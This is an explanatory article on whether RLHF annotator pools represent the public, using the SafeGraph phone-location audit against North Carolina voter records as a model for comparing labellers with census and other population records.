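# Whose preferences enter RLHF training data: checking annotator pools against population records

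## Preference labelling and the people who do it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it where nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer good, since most people can pick the better of two answers even when they could not have written either. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides the work into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model that predicts them, and finally tune the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Lambert writes that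 RLHF mostly shapes style and the subtler preferences that are hard to put into numbers.

Annotators are the people who compare or rate the outputs. Some belong to a crowdworker panel, which is the standing membership of a platform such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Others work for data companies under contract to a developer. All the annotators whose judgements enter one training dataset make up its labelling pool. Little information about these people is public. Lambert describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and notes that as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many teams also replace human labels with judgements from another AI model, and outsiders do not know what proportion of the labels for the latest systems come from AI.

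A developer who suspects that an annotator pool leaves out older people or ethnic minorities can compare it with a population record, an outside source that counts or lists people, such as a census or voter file. Researchers first used this design to check phone-location data against voter records. Applying it to annotators requires some knowledge of how labels are produced, because people can drop out at several points in the process, and a person's absence matters only through the labels they would have given.

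### From one choice to a tuned model

A preference label starts with a prompt and two outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The training data keep the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not the reason for it, which could have been the name, the caution or the fuller reply.

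Some interfaces ask annotators how strong their preference is. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Training still reduced each rating to a binary signal, as Lambert points out, so a strong preference counted no more than a slight one.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, the reward. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two rewards into a probability of choice:

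P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward higher by 1 raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a reward higher by 2 raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fitting the model means adjusting the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log P(winner preferred to loser) over the dataset.

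In the tuning step, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. Developers add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because tuning without it tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues give the solution to this trade-off, in which the tuned model produces an answer with probability proportional to the answer's probability under the starting model times e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward score and τ is the strength of the penalty.

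### When two groups disagree

The formula has a reward for each answer but no term for the person choosing. As Liu and colleagues observe, it assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. An invented example shows what happens when they do not. The prompt is "Please suggest a drink", taken from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), and the answers are coffee and tea. Group A chooses coffee 80% of the time, and group B chooses it 30% of the time. The two groups make up equal shares of the population, so coffee wins 55% of comparisons across the public.

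| Labels from group A | Labels from group B | Coffee wins | Fitted reward gap, coffee minus tea | Tuned model suggests coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 80% | 20% | 70% | 0.85 | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |

The last column assumes a light penalty, τ = 0.1, and a starting model that suggests each drink equally often. Tastes are identical in all three rows, so the difference in the supply of labels alone takes the tuned model from almost never suggesting coffee to almost always suggesting it. A heavier penalty reduces this effect, and at τ = 1 the model would suggest coffee exactly as often as the labels favoured it. Xiao and colleagues show that with no penalty, a 51% to 49% split among annotators is enough for the tuned model to give only the majority's answer.

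*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single reward fitted to feedback from several groups reproduces the average of their preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. The smaller a group's share, the larger the minimum distance between that reward and the group's own. In an experiment on film reviews, the majority wanted positive sentiment and hardly cared about length, while the minority wanted concise text and was indifferent to sentiment. The tuned model wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness, although short, positive text would have suited both groups.

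*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning combines annotators' preferences over many possible answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others each voter ranks below it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), direct preference optimization, which tunes the language model on the same labels without a separate reward model, also lacks any theory of whose preferences count.

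Each label counts separately, so annotators who label more have more influence on the training data. In the dataset behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators in five countries made a median of 67 comparisons each. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. An annotator pool could therefore match the population's age distribution and still take most of its labels from one age group, so an audit needs to count both annotators and labels.

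### From the public to the label

Survey researchers, who have studied a similar problem for decades, separate errors of representation (who answers) from errors of measurement (whether an answer captures what the researcher wanted to know). Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position*, a paper on what survey methods can offer machine learning, that preference labelling for RLHF is especially prone to both because it asks for opinions.

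The target population is the people whose preferences the developer wants the labels to represent. Eckman and colleagues leave open whether that means the people who use a model or everyone it affects. A platform can reach only some of them, and the mismatch between the reachable and the target population is called coverage error. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, recount the textbook case, the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936. The magazine approached 10 million Americans, drawn from its readers and from telephone and club membership lists, got about 2.4 million replies and predicted a decisive win for Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt took 62% of the vote. The lists had missed poorer voters, and more replies from the same lists would not have fixed that. For online research, *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) treats the platform itself as the list. *Decoding Alignment* (2025)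 reports that the annotators for Anthropic's 2022 preference data all lived in the United States, which excluded most of the world's English speakers.

Most people whom a platform could reach never join it. This can introduce selection error, because those who choose to join may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their labels. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a cyclist annoyed by cars in bike lanes, who is more likely both to volunteer to label photographs of parking violations and to see a violation in a doubtful photograph. The course slides *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) cite research finding that crowdworkers spend more time at home and more time alone. Comparing annotators' age and ethnicity with a census would not reveal either difference.

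Developers and platforms narrow the annotator pool further through screening. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project that collected preferences about how AI assistants handle private information, recruited on Prolific and admitted only people with a university degree, fluent English, an approval rate of at least 99%, at least 200 earlier submissions and an age of 21 or over. None of these rules refers to ethnicity or sets an upper age limit, but the degree rule excludes more older people than younger ones wherever older people are less likely to have a degree, and the submissions rule excludes anyone new to the platform. For its 2022 data, Anthropic mainly hired Mechanical Turk workers with the platform's "master" qualification and screened for the most prolific. Anthropic has said that, for later models, outside data work platforms engage and manage the workers, so those platforms may do some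 of the screening.

Eligible people then have to do the work. Those who do not are the source of nonresponse error. Only 24% of the people the *Literary Digest* approached replied, and Sarig and colleagues cite research that puts most of the poll's error at this point and not in the lists: voters who strongly disliked Roosevelt were readier to post their answers. Labelling jobs make nonresponse harder to see than a postal poll does. Annotators often continue until they choose to stop, so a person can be half absent, present in the list of names and nearly missing from the labels. (Eckman and colleagues use "selection bias" for the whole run of self-selection, which surveys usually call nonresponse bias. Keeping the terms apart helps an audit, because a recruiter can fix a screening rule more easily than a reluctance to take part.)

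Some finished labels never reach training. Lambert describes contracts in which data arrive in weekly batches and the developer expects to discard a larger share of the early ones for poor quality. Filtering out careless annotators would not change the pool's balance if carelessness is spread evenly, but filtering out those who disagree with other annotators would also remove people with minority tastes. Anthropic reported that it did not filter workers on agreement in 2022. Merging labels also reduces the influence of minority tastes. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, a paper on disagreement among annotators, note that major public preference datasets either use one annotator per item or collapse several labels into a consensus. In the drink example, a majority vote among three annotators from the pool with 80% of its labels from group A would raise coffee's share of wins from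 70% to 78% before anyone fitted a reward model.

Measurement error affects the labels that remain. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) split the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator and momentary noise such as fatigue. A stable tendency is a fault on a factual question, but on a question of taste it may be the preference the developer set out to collect, and Chew and colleagues extend their model to let the true answer differ from person to person. The instructions given to annotators also matter. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the researchers told annotators to give their own opinion, but the paper notes that preference collection often relies on an external rubric instead. If annotators apply a developer's rubric faithfully, their age and background should matter less, and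 an unrepresentative pool may do less damage than its make-up suggests.

Losses multiply across the five steps that determine whose labels are used: reach, joining, screening, doing the work and having labels kept. If older people get through each step at 80% of the rate of younger people, they supply about a third as many labels per person, even though the gap at any one step doesn't look alarming.

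### Measuring a gap and weighting it

Two measures describe gaps between an annotator pool and its target population. The coverage rate is the number of people from a group in the pool divided by the number in the population. A panel with 300 members over 65, in a city with 60,000 residents of that age, has a coverage rate of 0.5% for them. The coverage ratio is a group's share of the pool divided by its share of the population. A group that makes up 5% of annotators and 20% of adults has a coverage ratio of 0.25, and a ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. The ratio is more informative for labelling pools because they are so small relative to any national population that their coverage rates are all close to zero.

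Weighting counts each label from an underrepresented group more and each label from an overrepresented group less. In the drink example, group A supplied 80% of the labels but makes up half the public, so its labels get a weight of 50/80, or 0.625, and group B's get 50/20, or 2.5. Coffee's weighted share of wins is then 55%, the true figure. If group B had supplied no labels, there would be no group B labels to weight. Sarig and colleagues make the same point with a survey of North America that questions only United States residents, which no adjustment will make representative of Canada.

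An audit of a labelling pool therefore has to establish who is absent and whether their absence changes what the model learns. Both matter because, according to Eckman and colleagues, selection bias arises only when people's characteristics are linked both to whether they take part and to the labels they give. The weighted 55% was correct only because group B's annotators chose coffee as often as everyone else in group B, an assumption that statisticians call missing at random. A census can show that group B has too few annotators, but not which drink the absent ones would have chosen.

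## The original audit: checking phone-location data against voter records

During the COVID-19 pandemic, American health agencies used phone-location data to see where people were gathering. The most widely used dataset came from SafeGraph, which collected locations from roughly 47 million devices through apps whose users had agreed to share them, but did not disclose which apps. According to a reply in SafeGraph's forum thread *A few general questions about core and pattern data*, the company did not use stratified sampling, in which a researcher draws a set number of people from each area or group, to build its panel of devices. To protect privacy, SafeGraph gave researchers only visit counts for places such as shops, parks and churches, without the visitors' age or race.

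Coston, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, had good reason to suspect that phone-location data underrepresented some groups. In 2019, 96% of Americans aged 18 to 29 owned a smartphone, against 53% of those over 65. Ownership hardly differed by race (82% of white, 80% of Latinx and 79% of African American people), but phone owners also differ in which apps they install and whether they are willing to share their location. COVID-19 was deadlier for older people and hit minority communities disproportionately, so relying on data that underrepresented these groups could send tests and masks to the wrong places. The researchers devised a way to check for this without knowing anything about the phones' users.

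### An election as a count of visitors

To check SafeGraph's counts, the researchers needed places where someone else had counted visitors and recorded their ages and races. They considered sports stadiums, which track attendance closely, but nobody has precise demographics for the crowds, and the number of fans who hold parties outside the stadium may vary with the audience.

Voter records show both how many people voted at a polling place and their demographics. North Carolina's records distinguish people who voted in person on election day from those who voted early or by post, so the researchers could tell who had gone to a particular building on 6 November 2018. They took each voter's age, race, precinct and turnout from L2, a private company that compiles public voter records, and used a state list to connect precincts to polling places. They then matched the polling places to SafeGraph's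 list of places by name and address.

The final sample included 20.8% of the state's polling places, or 558 sites with 539,607 voters. SafeGraph's matching service matched 77.6% of polling places to a location in its data. Removing matches with conflicting addresses reduced this to 47.7%, and removing places with several possible matches reduced it to 42.4%. Removing places whose precinct names differed between the two sets of records left 30.1%. The researchers then excluded schools, for reasons given below, which brought the share down to the final 20.8%.

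These voters closely resembled the full set of 1,581,937. Their mean age was 52.6 (52.8 in the full set), 25% were over 65 (26%), and 70% were white (71%). The polling places in the audit were busier than average, with a mean of about 970 voters each. The same figures imply a mean of about 590 across all polling places.

The race field is the weakest part of the voter file. When voters leave it blank, companies such as L2 estimate it. A Pew Research Center study of five such companies found that their estimates were 79% accurate overall and 67% accurate for African Americans. Pew also found that the companies agreed on turnout 85% of the time. Coston and colleagues say that figure is from the 2018 election, but Pew published it in February 2018, so it must describe earlier voting.

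### From device counts to coverage

Polling places such as community centres and fire stations have other visitors too. For each place, the researchers estimated this ordinary traffic by averaging the device counts from the day before and the day after the election. They subtracted the estimate from the election-day count and divided what remained by the number of voters:

coverage = (devices on election day − average of the two adjacent days) / voters

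Suppose SafeGraph counted 30 devices at a church hall on election day, 8 the day before and 12 the day after. The baseline is the average of those other two days, 10, which leaves 20 devices attributed to voting. If 1,000 people voted there, coverage is 2%.

Before looking at age or race, the researchers checked whether the device counts tracked voting. They used a rank correlation, which ranks the polling places on each of two measures and compares the rankings. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical rankings, and a few extreme places have little effect on it. The correlation between extra devices and actual turnout was 0.383. SafeGraph's data therefore reflected the broad pattern of voting but predicted turnout at individual polling places poorly. Among places with 20 extra devices, actual turnout ranged from roughly 300 to 2,300.

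Coverage averaged between 1% and 2%, far less than the 7.2% of the US population that SafeGraph's panel included in 2018, according to *Understanding the bias of mobile location data across spatial scales* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2024). Many voters whose phones belonged to the panel must therefore have gone unrecorded at the polling place. One likely reason is that some devices show up only while their owner is actively using a particular app, as *Spatial and Temporal Characterization of Activity in Public Space, 2019–2020* notes. Low coverage can mean that few voters belonged to the panel, or that the panel missed their visit.

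### Ordinary weekdays as a placebo

On election day, coverage had a rank correlation of −0.14 with the share of voters over 65 (p < 0.001) and −0.11 with the share who were not white (p = 0.0067). These p-values come from conventional tests, which cannot rule out that differences between the buildings where people voted produced the correlations. If younger people tended to vote in busy community centres and older people in quiet fire stations, errors in estimating ordinary traffic could produce a correlation with age even if SafeGraph captured every age group equally well.

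The researchers therefore repeated the calculation for 40 other weekdays in October and November 2018. Each time they took that day's device count, subtracted the average for the neighbouring days, and divided by the election-day turnout. They then correlated the result with the ages and races of the same election-day voters. Nobody was voting on those other days, so any correlation had to come from chance or from lasting features of the buildings. Coston and colleagues say disparate coverage exists when the election-day correlation differs from the distribution of these placebo correlations.

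The audit's p-value is the proportion of 41 days, including election day itself, with a correlation at least as negative as election day's. The smallest possible value is therefore 1/41, or 0.024. Both age and race reached it, meaning that no ordinary weekday had a correlation as negative as election day's. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the gap, since a correlation of −0.5 would also have given 0.024. The 40 comparison days also provide less evidence than 40 independent days would, because each day's traffic helps set the baseline for the days on either side.

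Age and race needed a joint test because the places with younger voters also tended to have more non-white voters. For each of the 41 days, the researchers fitted a linear regression:

coverage = α × (% over 65) + β × (% non-white) + γ

Here α is the change in coverage associated with one more percentage point of voters over 65 among places with the same racial make-up, and β is the corresponding change for race. The age coefficient was again more negative on election day than on any ordinary weekday. For race the p-value was 0.049, or 2/41, because one ordinary weekday had a coefficient at least as negative as election day's. Both tests are for lower coverage only. Doubling the p-values to allow for differences in either direction gives 0.049 for age and 0.098 for race, which makes the evidence on race noticeably weaker.

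### How large the gap was

The election-day regression puts α at −0.035 and β at −0.012, with coverage in percentage points. It predicts coverage of about 2.4% at a place where 10% of voters are over 65 and 10% are non-white, and about 1.0% where both shares are 40%. Age and race together account for only about 4% of the variation in coverage between places, because the counts at single buildings are so noisy. Averaging over many buildings removes much of that noise and leaves the gap in coverage visible.

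Coston and colleagues also divided the polling places into quarters by age and by race. The table shows coverage for each combination, with the number of polling places in brackets.

| | Whitest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Least white quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest quarter | 3% (12) | 2% (32) | 1.3% (45) | 1% (51) |
| Second quarter | 1.8% (30) | 1.2% (43) | 1.3% (35) | 1.5% (32) |
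| Third quarter | 1.5% (41) | 1.7% (38) | 0.7% (35) | 0.6% (25) |
| Oldest quarter | 1.1% (57) | 1.1% (27) | 1.2% (24) | 0.7% (31) |

Coverage falls from 3% in the youngest, whitest group to 0.7% in the oldest, least white one. Stanford HAI's *Finding the COVID-19 Victims that Big Data Misses* (2021), the university's own account of the research, highlights that traffic at the young, white places was more than four times as likely to appear in the data. That ratio depends heavily on 12 polling places with about 8,000 voters in total. The rest of the table shows the same pattern, but the differences are smaller and it does not hold in every row. There is also no good evidence that places with both older and non-white voters lost more coverage than the separate effects of age and race would predict. When the researchers added a term for the combination, its estimate was no larger than its standard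 error.

To illustrate the gap's practical effect, the researchers imagined an agency handing out masks in proportion to SafeGraph traffic. They split the places at the median for age and for race, and used actual turnout to calculate the correct shares. The older, less white places would have received 13% of the masks instead of 21%, a shortfall of 37%. The younger, whiter places would have received 33% instead of 25%. The two mixed groups would have received within 10% of the correct amount.

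If an agency used SafeGraph traffic to choose the busiest places for testing sites, its ranking would have similar errors. Among 558 places, each extra percentage point of voters over 65 was associated with a ranking about 5 positions too low, and each extra point of non-white voters with a ranking a little under one position too low.

### Why SafeGraph's own check found no problem

SafeGraph had already compared its panel with the census and described it as "well-sampled across demographic categories". Coston and colleagues credit the company for publishing its data and code. The problem is how SafeGraph filled in the missing demographics.

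SafeGraph took the place where each device spent most nights as its home and assigned the device to the census block group there. A block group is the smallest area for which the US census publishes data and typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. SafeGraph then assumed that device owners in each block group had the same demographic make-up as its residents, added up the results for the whole country, and compared each demographic group's share of devices with its share of the population. Li and colleagues, who use the same method, report bias as the coverage ratio minus 1, so zero means parity.

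In a hypothetical case, every block group has 1,000 residents, 200 of them over 65, and 70 devices, all belonging to younger people. Because 20% of the residents are over 65, the method assigns 20% of the devices to that age group. The estimated bias is zero, although the panel contains no older people. The method can detect a shortage only when neighbourhoods with many older residents have fewer devices. It should work better for ethnicity than for age wherever neighbourhoods are more segregated by ethnicity.

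The national comparison also examined one characteristic at a time. White Americans are older on average than non-white Americans, so if a panel under-represents both older and non-white people, each shortage partly hides the other. In the North Carolina data, each additional percentage point of voters over 65 was associated with a 0.028-point drop in coverage when the regression included only age, and a 0.035-point drop when it also included race.

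Using national totals introduced other errors. The home estimates are unreliable for people who work at night, and some block groups appeared to have four times as many devices as residents. Li and colleagues report that SafeGraph found correlations above 0.99 between devices and population across groups defined by race, education or income. Correlations can be that high even when coverage differs widely between groups. For example, if three groups of 200,000, 40,000 and 20,000 people have 20,000, 2,000 and 1,000 devices, the correlation is above 0.99, although the largest group has twice the coverage of the other two.

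SafeGraph claimed less accuracy for small areas. Its correlation between devices and population was 0.966 for counties but 0.176 for block groups, and it advised caution in analyses of just a few block groups. When Bhattacharyya (2021) reported the audit for the *Wall Street Journal*, a SafeGraph spokesperson replied that the company gave researchers tools to adjust for bias. Eli Fenichel, a Yale economist who had used such data, told Bhattacharyya there were no "huge red flags" at the national level but problems appeared "the finer you drill down".

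### What the audit has to assume

Coston and colleagues state their assumptions, which can be only partly tested. One, which they call "no induced confounding", is that their method of estimating coverage did not itself create a link with age or race. Data from the ordinary weekdays can be used to test this for anything that stays the same from day to day, such as the difference between busy community centres and quiet fire stations.

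The researchers cannot test for errors that occur only on election day. Suppose a fire station usually has 10 devices from other visitors but closes to everyone except voters on election day. If SafeGraph counts 20 devices, all carried by voters, the researchers would still subtract the usual 10, so their estimate of coverage would be half the true value. If this happened more often at places with older voters, it would create a false age gap that data from ordinary weekdays could not reveal. The researchers think this is unlikely because most polling places are public buildings.

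The baseline adjustment gave negative numbers of voters at some schools, partly because school holidays and sports events make traffic jump from day to day. The count changed by more than 100 devices between adjacent days in 169 cases, all at schools. The researchers therefore excluded schools. At the remaining places, the choice of baseline mattered little. Using two days on each side gave correlations of −0.13 for age and −0.11 for race, and predicting ordinary traffic with a regression gave −0.13 and −0.10.

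Extending the result from people voting on one Tuesday to the whole population on other days requires a further assumption, "no selection bias". It would fail if older people who don't vote were more likely to use smartphones than older people who do, or if older voters left their phones at home only when they went to vote, while younger voters always took theirs. Coston and colleagues consider both unlikely and note that a test would require another dataset. The second possibility deserves more weight than they give it. The polling-place data seem to have missed most of the phones in the panel, so even a modest age difference in how people use their phones on a short errand could explain much of the gap.

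The electorate's make-up is less of a concern. Voters are older and whiter than the general population, but that alone does not break the assumption, and the researchers suggest this difference could have led them to underestimate the gap. The assumption would fail if SafeGraph captured voters better or worse than non-voters of the same age or race. The missing-at-random assumption creates the same kind of difficulty for labelling pools.

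### Places and people

The audit found lower coverage at places with more older voters, but this doesn't show that SafeGraph was less likely to capture an older person than a younger one. Coston and colleagues warn against this ecological fallacy, which is inferring something about individuals from a pattern among places or groups.

In this invented example, two polling places have 1,000 voters each. SafeGraph reports 30 devices at place A and 10 at place B, but not their owners' ages. Both breakdowns below fit those totals.

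| | Place A (100 over 65, 900 younger) | Place B (500 over 65, 500 younger) | Coverage of people over 65 | Coverage of younger people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people missed more often | 1 older, 29 younger | 1 older, 9 younger | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Younger people missed more often | 5 older, 25 younger | 10 older, 0 younger | 2.5% | 1.8% |

In both rows, the place with more older voters has a third as much coverage as the other, but in the lower row older people are better covered than younger people. That row is far-fetched because many fewer older people own smartphones. More realistically, rural areas may have both older residents and poor phone reception, so SafeGraph misses people of every age there. Coston and colleagues argue that an agency deciding where to send masks has the same problem either way, since the older places still get too few masks. The difference does matter to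 anyone who wants to know why the devices are missing or plans to correct the data by giving older people's records more weight.

The audit's finding is about polling locations, as Bhattacharyya accurately describes it, but the paper's own abstract words it as a finding about people, calling older and non-white voters "less likely to be captured by mobility data". Stanford HAI adds a reason, which is that people over 65 are less likely to carry smartphones or turn on apps that relay their location. The ownership figures make that plausible for age, but the audit did not test it. For race, the figures offer almost no support, since ownership was nearly equal. SafeGraph's privacy rules meant the audit could not count individual voters by age or race, whereas a labelling platform that knows its annotators' ages could count them directly.

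### Later checks

The audit is hard to repeat because polling places change from one election to the next, no national database records their locations, and matching them to precincts and to SafeGraph's list takes a lot of manual work in each area. Li and colleagues add that few events both draw large crowds and record who came. They suggest high schools with known enrollments as another possible test.

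Li and colleagues' own study covers the whole United States from 2018 to 2022 but uses SafeGraph's neighbourhood method, so it doesn't replicate the audit. They found that most groups' shares were within about 5% of parity. In the median state in 2018, people over 65 were under-represented by 1.0% and Black people were over-represented by 8.8%. By 2022, Black people were under-represented by 7.1%. They also cite an earlier analysis that found balanced sampling across North Carolina, where the voter records had revealed a gap. These results do not refute the audit, because a method that assumes each block group's devices match its residents cannot detect gaps inside a block group. Li and colleagues accept that their approach is inadequate for small areas, but it is still a normal way to check phone data. *Correcting temporal bias in mobility data using time-use surveys* (2026) lists comparing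 home block groups with the census as the way to look for demographic bias.

Cabrera and Rowe (2025), in *A systematic machine learning approach to measure and assess biases*, also measured coverage place by place, but in Britain and against a census instead of a voter file. For each local authority district, they divided the number of users in each of four phone datasets by the 2021 census population. Coverage varied with the districts' age, education, occupation and rurality, often in complicated ways. Datasets that drew on many apps were not reliably less biased than those from a single app. Like the North Carolina audit, this one describes places rather than individual users, and it assumes the census count is correct.

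North Carolina's pattern may not hold elsewhere. In *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon*, den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara (2025) analysed phone data from the ten largest US cities in April 2019 and doubted that any single correction would work everywhere. They linked each device to the demographics of its home neighbourhood and measured how many location points people produced, rather than whether people appeared in the data at all. Poorer neighbourhoods and those with more Black residents generally produced less data, but the strength of the pattern varied widely. A high share of Black residents lowered the predicted amount by up to 16.4% in Los Angeles but only 1.4% in San Jose. Neighbourhoods with more graduates produced less data in New York and more in the other nine cities. For half the cities, a model trained on the other nine did considerably worse on the city it had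 not seen.

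## Choosing the population and the records to compare with

The phone-location audit had a clear standard. Researchers and agencies were using SafeGraph's data to study everyone's movements, so older voters should have appeared in it as often as younger ones. A labelling pool has no such standard until someone decides whose preferences the labels should reflect, and some developers never meant their annotators to represent the public.

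### Whether the pool should represent anyone

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's judgement to cases its staff have no time to decide, supply evidence, or hold authority over the model as representatives of the public. Developers rarely say which role they have in mind, although the role determines whether a coverage gap is a fault.

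Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to tune a language model with RLHF. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly on agreement with those preferences, with 75% as a soft cut-off. Coyne considers worries about representation misplaced for such annotators, since people hired to apply the developer's judgment may well resemble its staff. The relevant check is how often they agree with the developer. Members of the public may still object to a company's tastes shaping a widely used model, but hiring more older annotators to apply the same tastes would not address that objection. If the developer itself aims to follow the community's standards, however, its annotators do need to reflect the community.

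Evidence can concern facts or other people's views. Annotators who check a medication dosage need medical knowledge, and comparing them with a census doesn't show whether they have it. Coyne argues that the people exposed to a harm are often the only ones who can foresee it, so the pool should include many kinds of people, though not necessarily in population proportions. The coverage ratio is a poor guide here. A pool of 100 with one person from a group that makes up 1% of the population has a ratio of 1, but it relies on that one person's experience of what harms the group.

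If annotators supply evidence about the community's views, such as whether people would find a joke offensive, a gap between the pool and the community is a fault because it can bias the estimate. Coyne accepts that a few very perceptive annotators might judge the community's views well, but treats a pool that mirrors the community as the default. Coyne also counts exclusion from such a pool as a harm in itself, comparable to a group's absence from politics or art.

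Annotators have authority when the developer has agreed to follow their decisions, as if they were a small legislature. Because nobody elected them, their claim to decide depends on their being a random, representative sample of the public. Leaving a group out is therefore a fault even if its members would have given exactly the same labels. Matching the census on age and ethnicity would not be enough, because crowdworkers volunteer and so are not a random sample. Few existing pools could claim this authority, since developers seldom agree explicitly to be bound by their annotators.

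An auditor can often infer the annotators' role from how the developer runs the work. Asking which answer best fits company policy, or testing annotators against the developer's own answers, suggests the extension role. Asking whether most people would find an answer offensive suggests that the annotators' judgements serve as evidence about the community. Many instructions fit several roles. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether they should apply the company's standards, their own or the public's. Coyne most sharply criticises developers who present annotators' judgements as independent while controlling them, which can make responsibility for a harmful model seem to lie with the annotators. An audit is especially useful when a developer publicly claims this independence, because it can test the claim.

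One pool may also serve several roles. Coyne recommends separate labelling processes for different qualities, with style left mainly to the developer, offensiveness to evidence about community standards, and political controversies to annotators with authority. An audit should therefore separate labels by task where it can. Exempting style needs care because, by Lambert's account, style is much of what RLHF changes. Coyne bases the exemption on the developer's property rights, but accepts that annotators may know things about customers' tastes that the developer does not. For example, a pool with few older people would provide little evidence about whether older readers find an answer too long or too full of jargon.

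### Adults, users or everyone affected

Where a gap in representation would be a fault, the auditor has to choose a population to compare the annotators with. Suppose a developer hires 1,000 annotators in one country, of whom 5% are over 65 and 12% belong to ethnic minorities. The table compares this pool with three possible target populations, using invented percentages.

| Target population | Share over 65 | Coverage ratio, over 65 | Share from ethnic minorities | Coverage ratio, ethnic minorities |
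|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country's adults | 23% | 0.22 | 18% | 0.67 |
| The model's current users | 6% | 0.83 | 22% | 0.55 |
| Patients in hospitals that use the model | 45% | 0.11 | 15% | 0.80 |

Compared with all adults, the pool is severely short of older people and less severely short of minorities. Compared with users, its main problem is the shortage of minorities. Compared with patients, it is fairly close to parity on ethnicity but has almost no older people. The annotators are the same in all three rows, so a developer who picks the population after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the pool look representative. The auditor should choose the population in advance or report the ratios for more than one.

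A country's adults are the easiest population to compare annotators with, because official counts are public. This comparison suits a developer who says that a model reflects the public's values, but it works much less well for a model with users in a hundred countries. National totals also don't show which people the model reaches.

Current users have a stronger claim on questions of convenience and taste, but the model helps determine who they are. If older people try it, dislike the answers and leave, the share of users over 65 falls towards the share of annotators over 65. The coverage ratio then rises towards 1 while the model serves older people worse. Outsiders have to rely on the developer for data on users, and the developer may not know users' ages or ethnicity. The developer must also decide whether to count each user once or in proportion to use, since a few heavy users may account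 for a large share of the conversations.

The people affected by a model include some who never use it, such as patients whose doctors consult it or applicants whose letters it sorts. Everyone affected is the population that best fits the authority role, because these people live with the resulting decisions. No record lists them all, so an auditor has to take one use of the model at a time and find records for that use, such as a hospital's patient statistics.

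### What the records contain

Most of the usable records describe residents or voters, so they fit the first of these populations far better than the others.

| Record | People included | People often missing or wrongly included | Ethnicity | How current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | All residents | Misses some minorities, renters and young men; counts some people twice | Answers on the form, with gaps filled by estimates | Usually every ten years |
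| Large official survey | A sample of residents | Misses people who refuse or are hard to reach; has few members of small groups | Respondents' answers | Often yearly |
| Population register | Everyone officially resident | Misses people without official residence; may keep those who have moved abroad | Often only country of birth | Continuous |
| Voter file | Registered voters, plus other adults in some American files | Misses many non-citizens, unregistered people and recent movers | Recorded in some American states and estimated elsewhere; absent from Britain's register | Changes with registrations and elections |

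Censuses have the best published error figures. In England and Wales, 97% of people responded in 2021, according to the *Census 2021 General report for England and Wales* by the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Response was 98% among white British people and at least 92% in each of the other 18 ethnic groups. In 2011, it was as low as 64% among people who described themselves as "Other Black". ONS uses a separate survey to estimate how many people did not respond, and adjusts its counts to include them. Only 1.3% of people left the ethnicity question blank, and 0.2% left the age question blank.

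The American figures describe errors that remained in the final count. In *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022), the U.S. Census Bureau estimates that the count was 4.99% too low for Hispanic people and 3.30% too low for Black people, but 1.64% too high for non-Hispanic white people and 2.62% too high for Asian people. Among people aged 50 and over, it was 0.55% too high for men and 2.63% too high for women. The estimates exclude nursing homes, where many of the oldest people live.

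Errors of this size are small compared with the gaps an audit looks for. If Hispanic annotators have a coverage ratio of 0.50 against the 2020 census, correcting the census would lower it to about 0.48. An undercount of minorities makes a pool look slightly more representative than it is, and an overcount of older people makes it look slightly less representative. The age of the record can matter more, since the 2020 and 2021 counts are now five to six years old. Large official surveys such as the American Community Survey provide newer shares, but with more random error for small groups.

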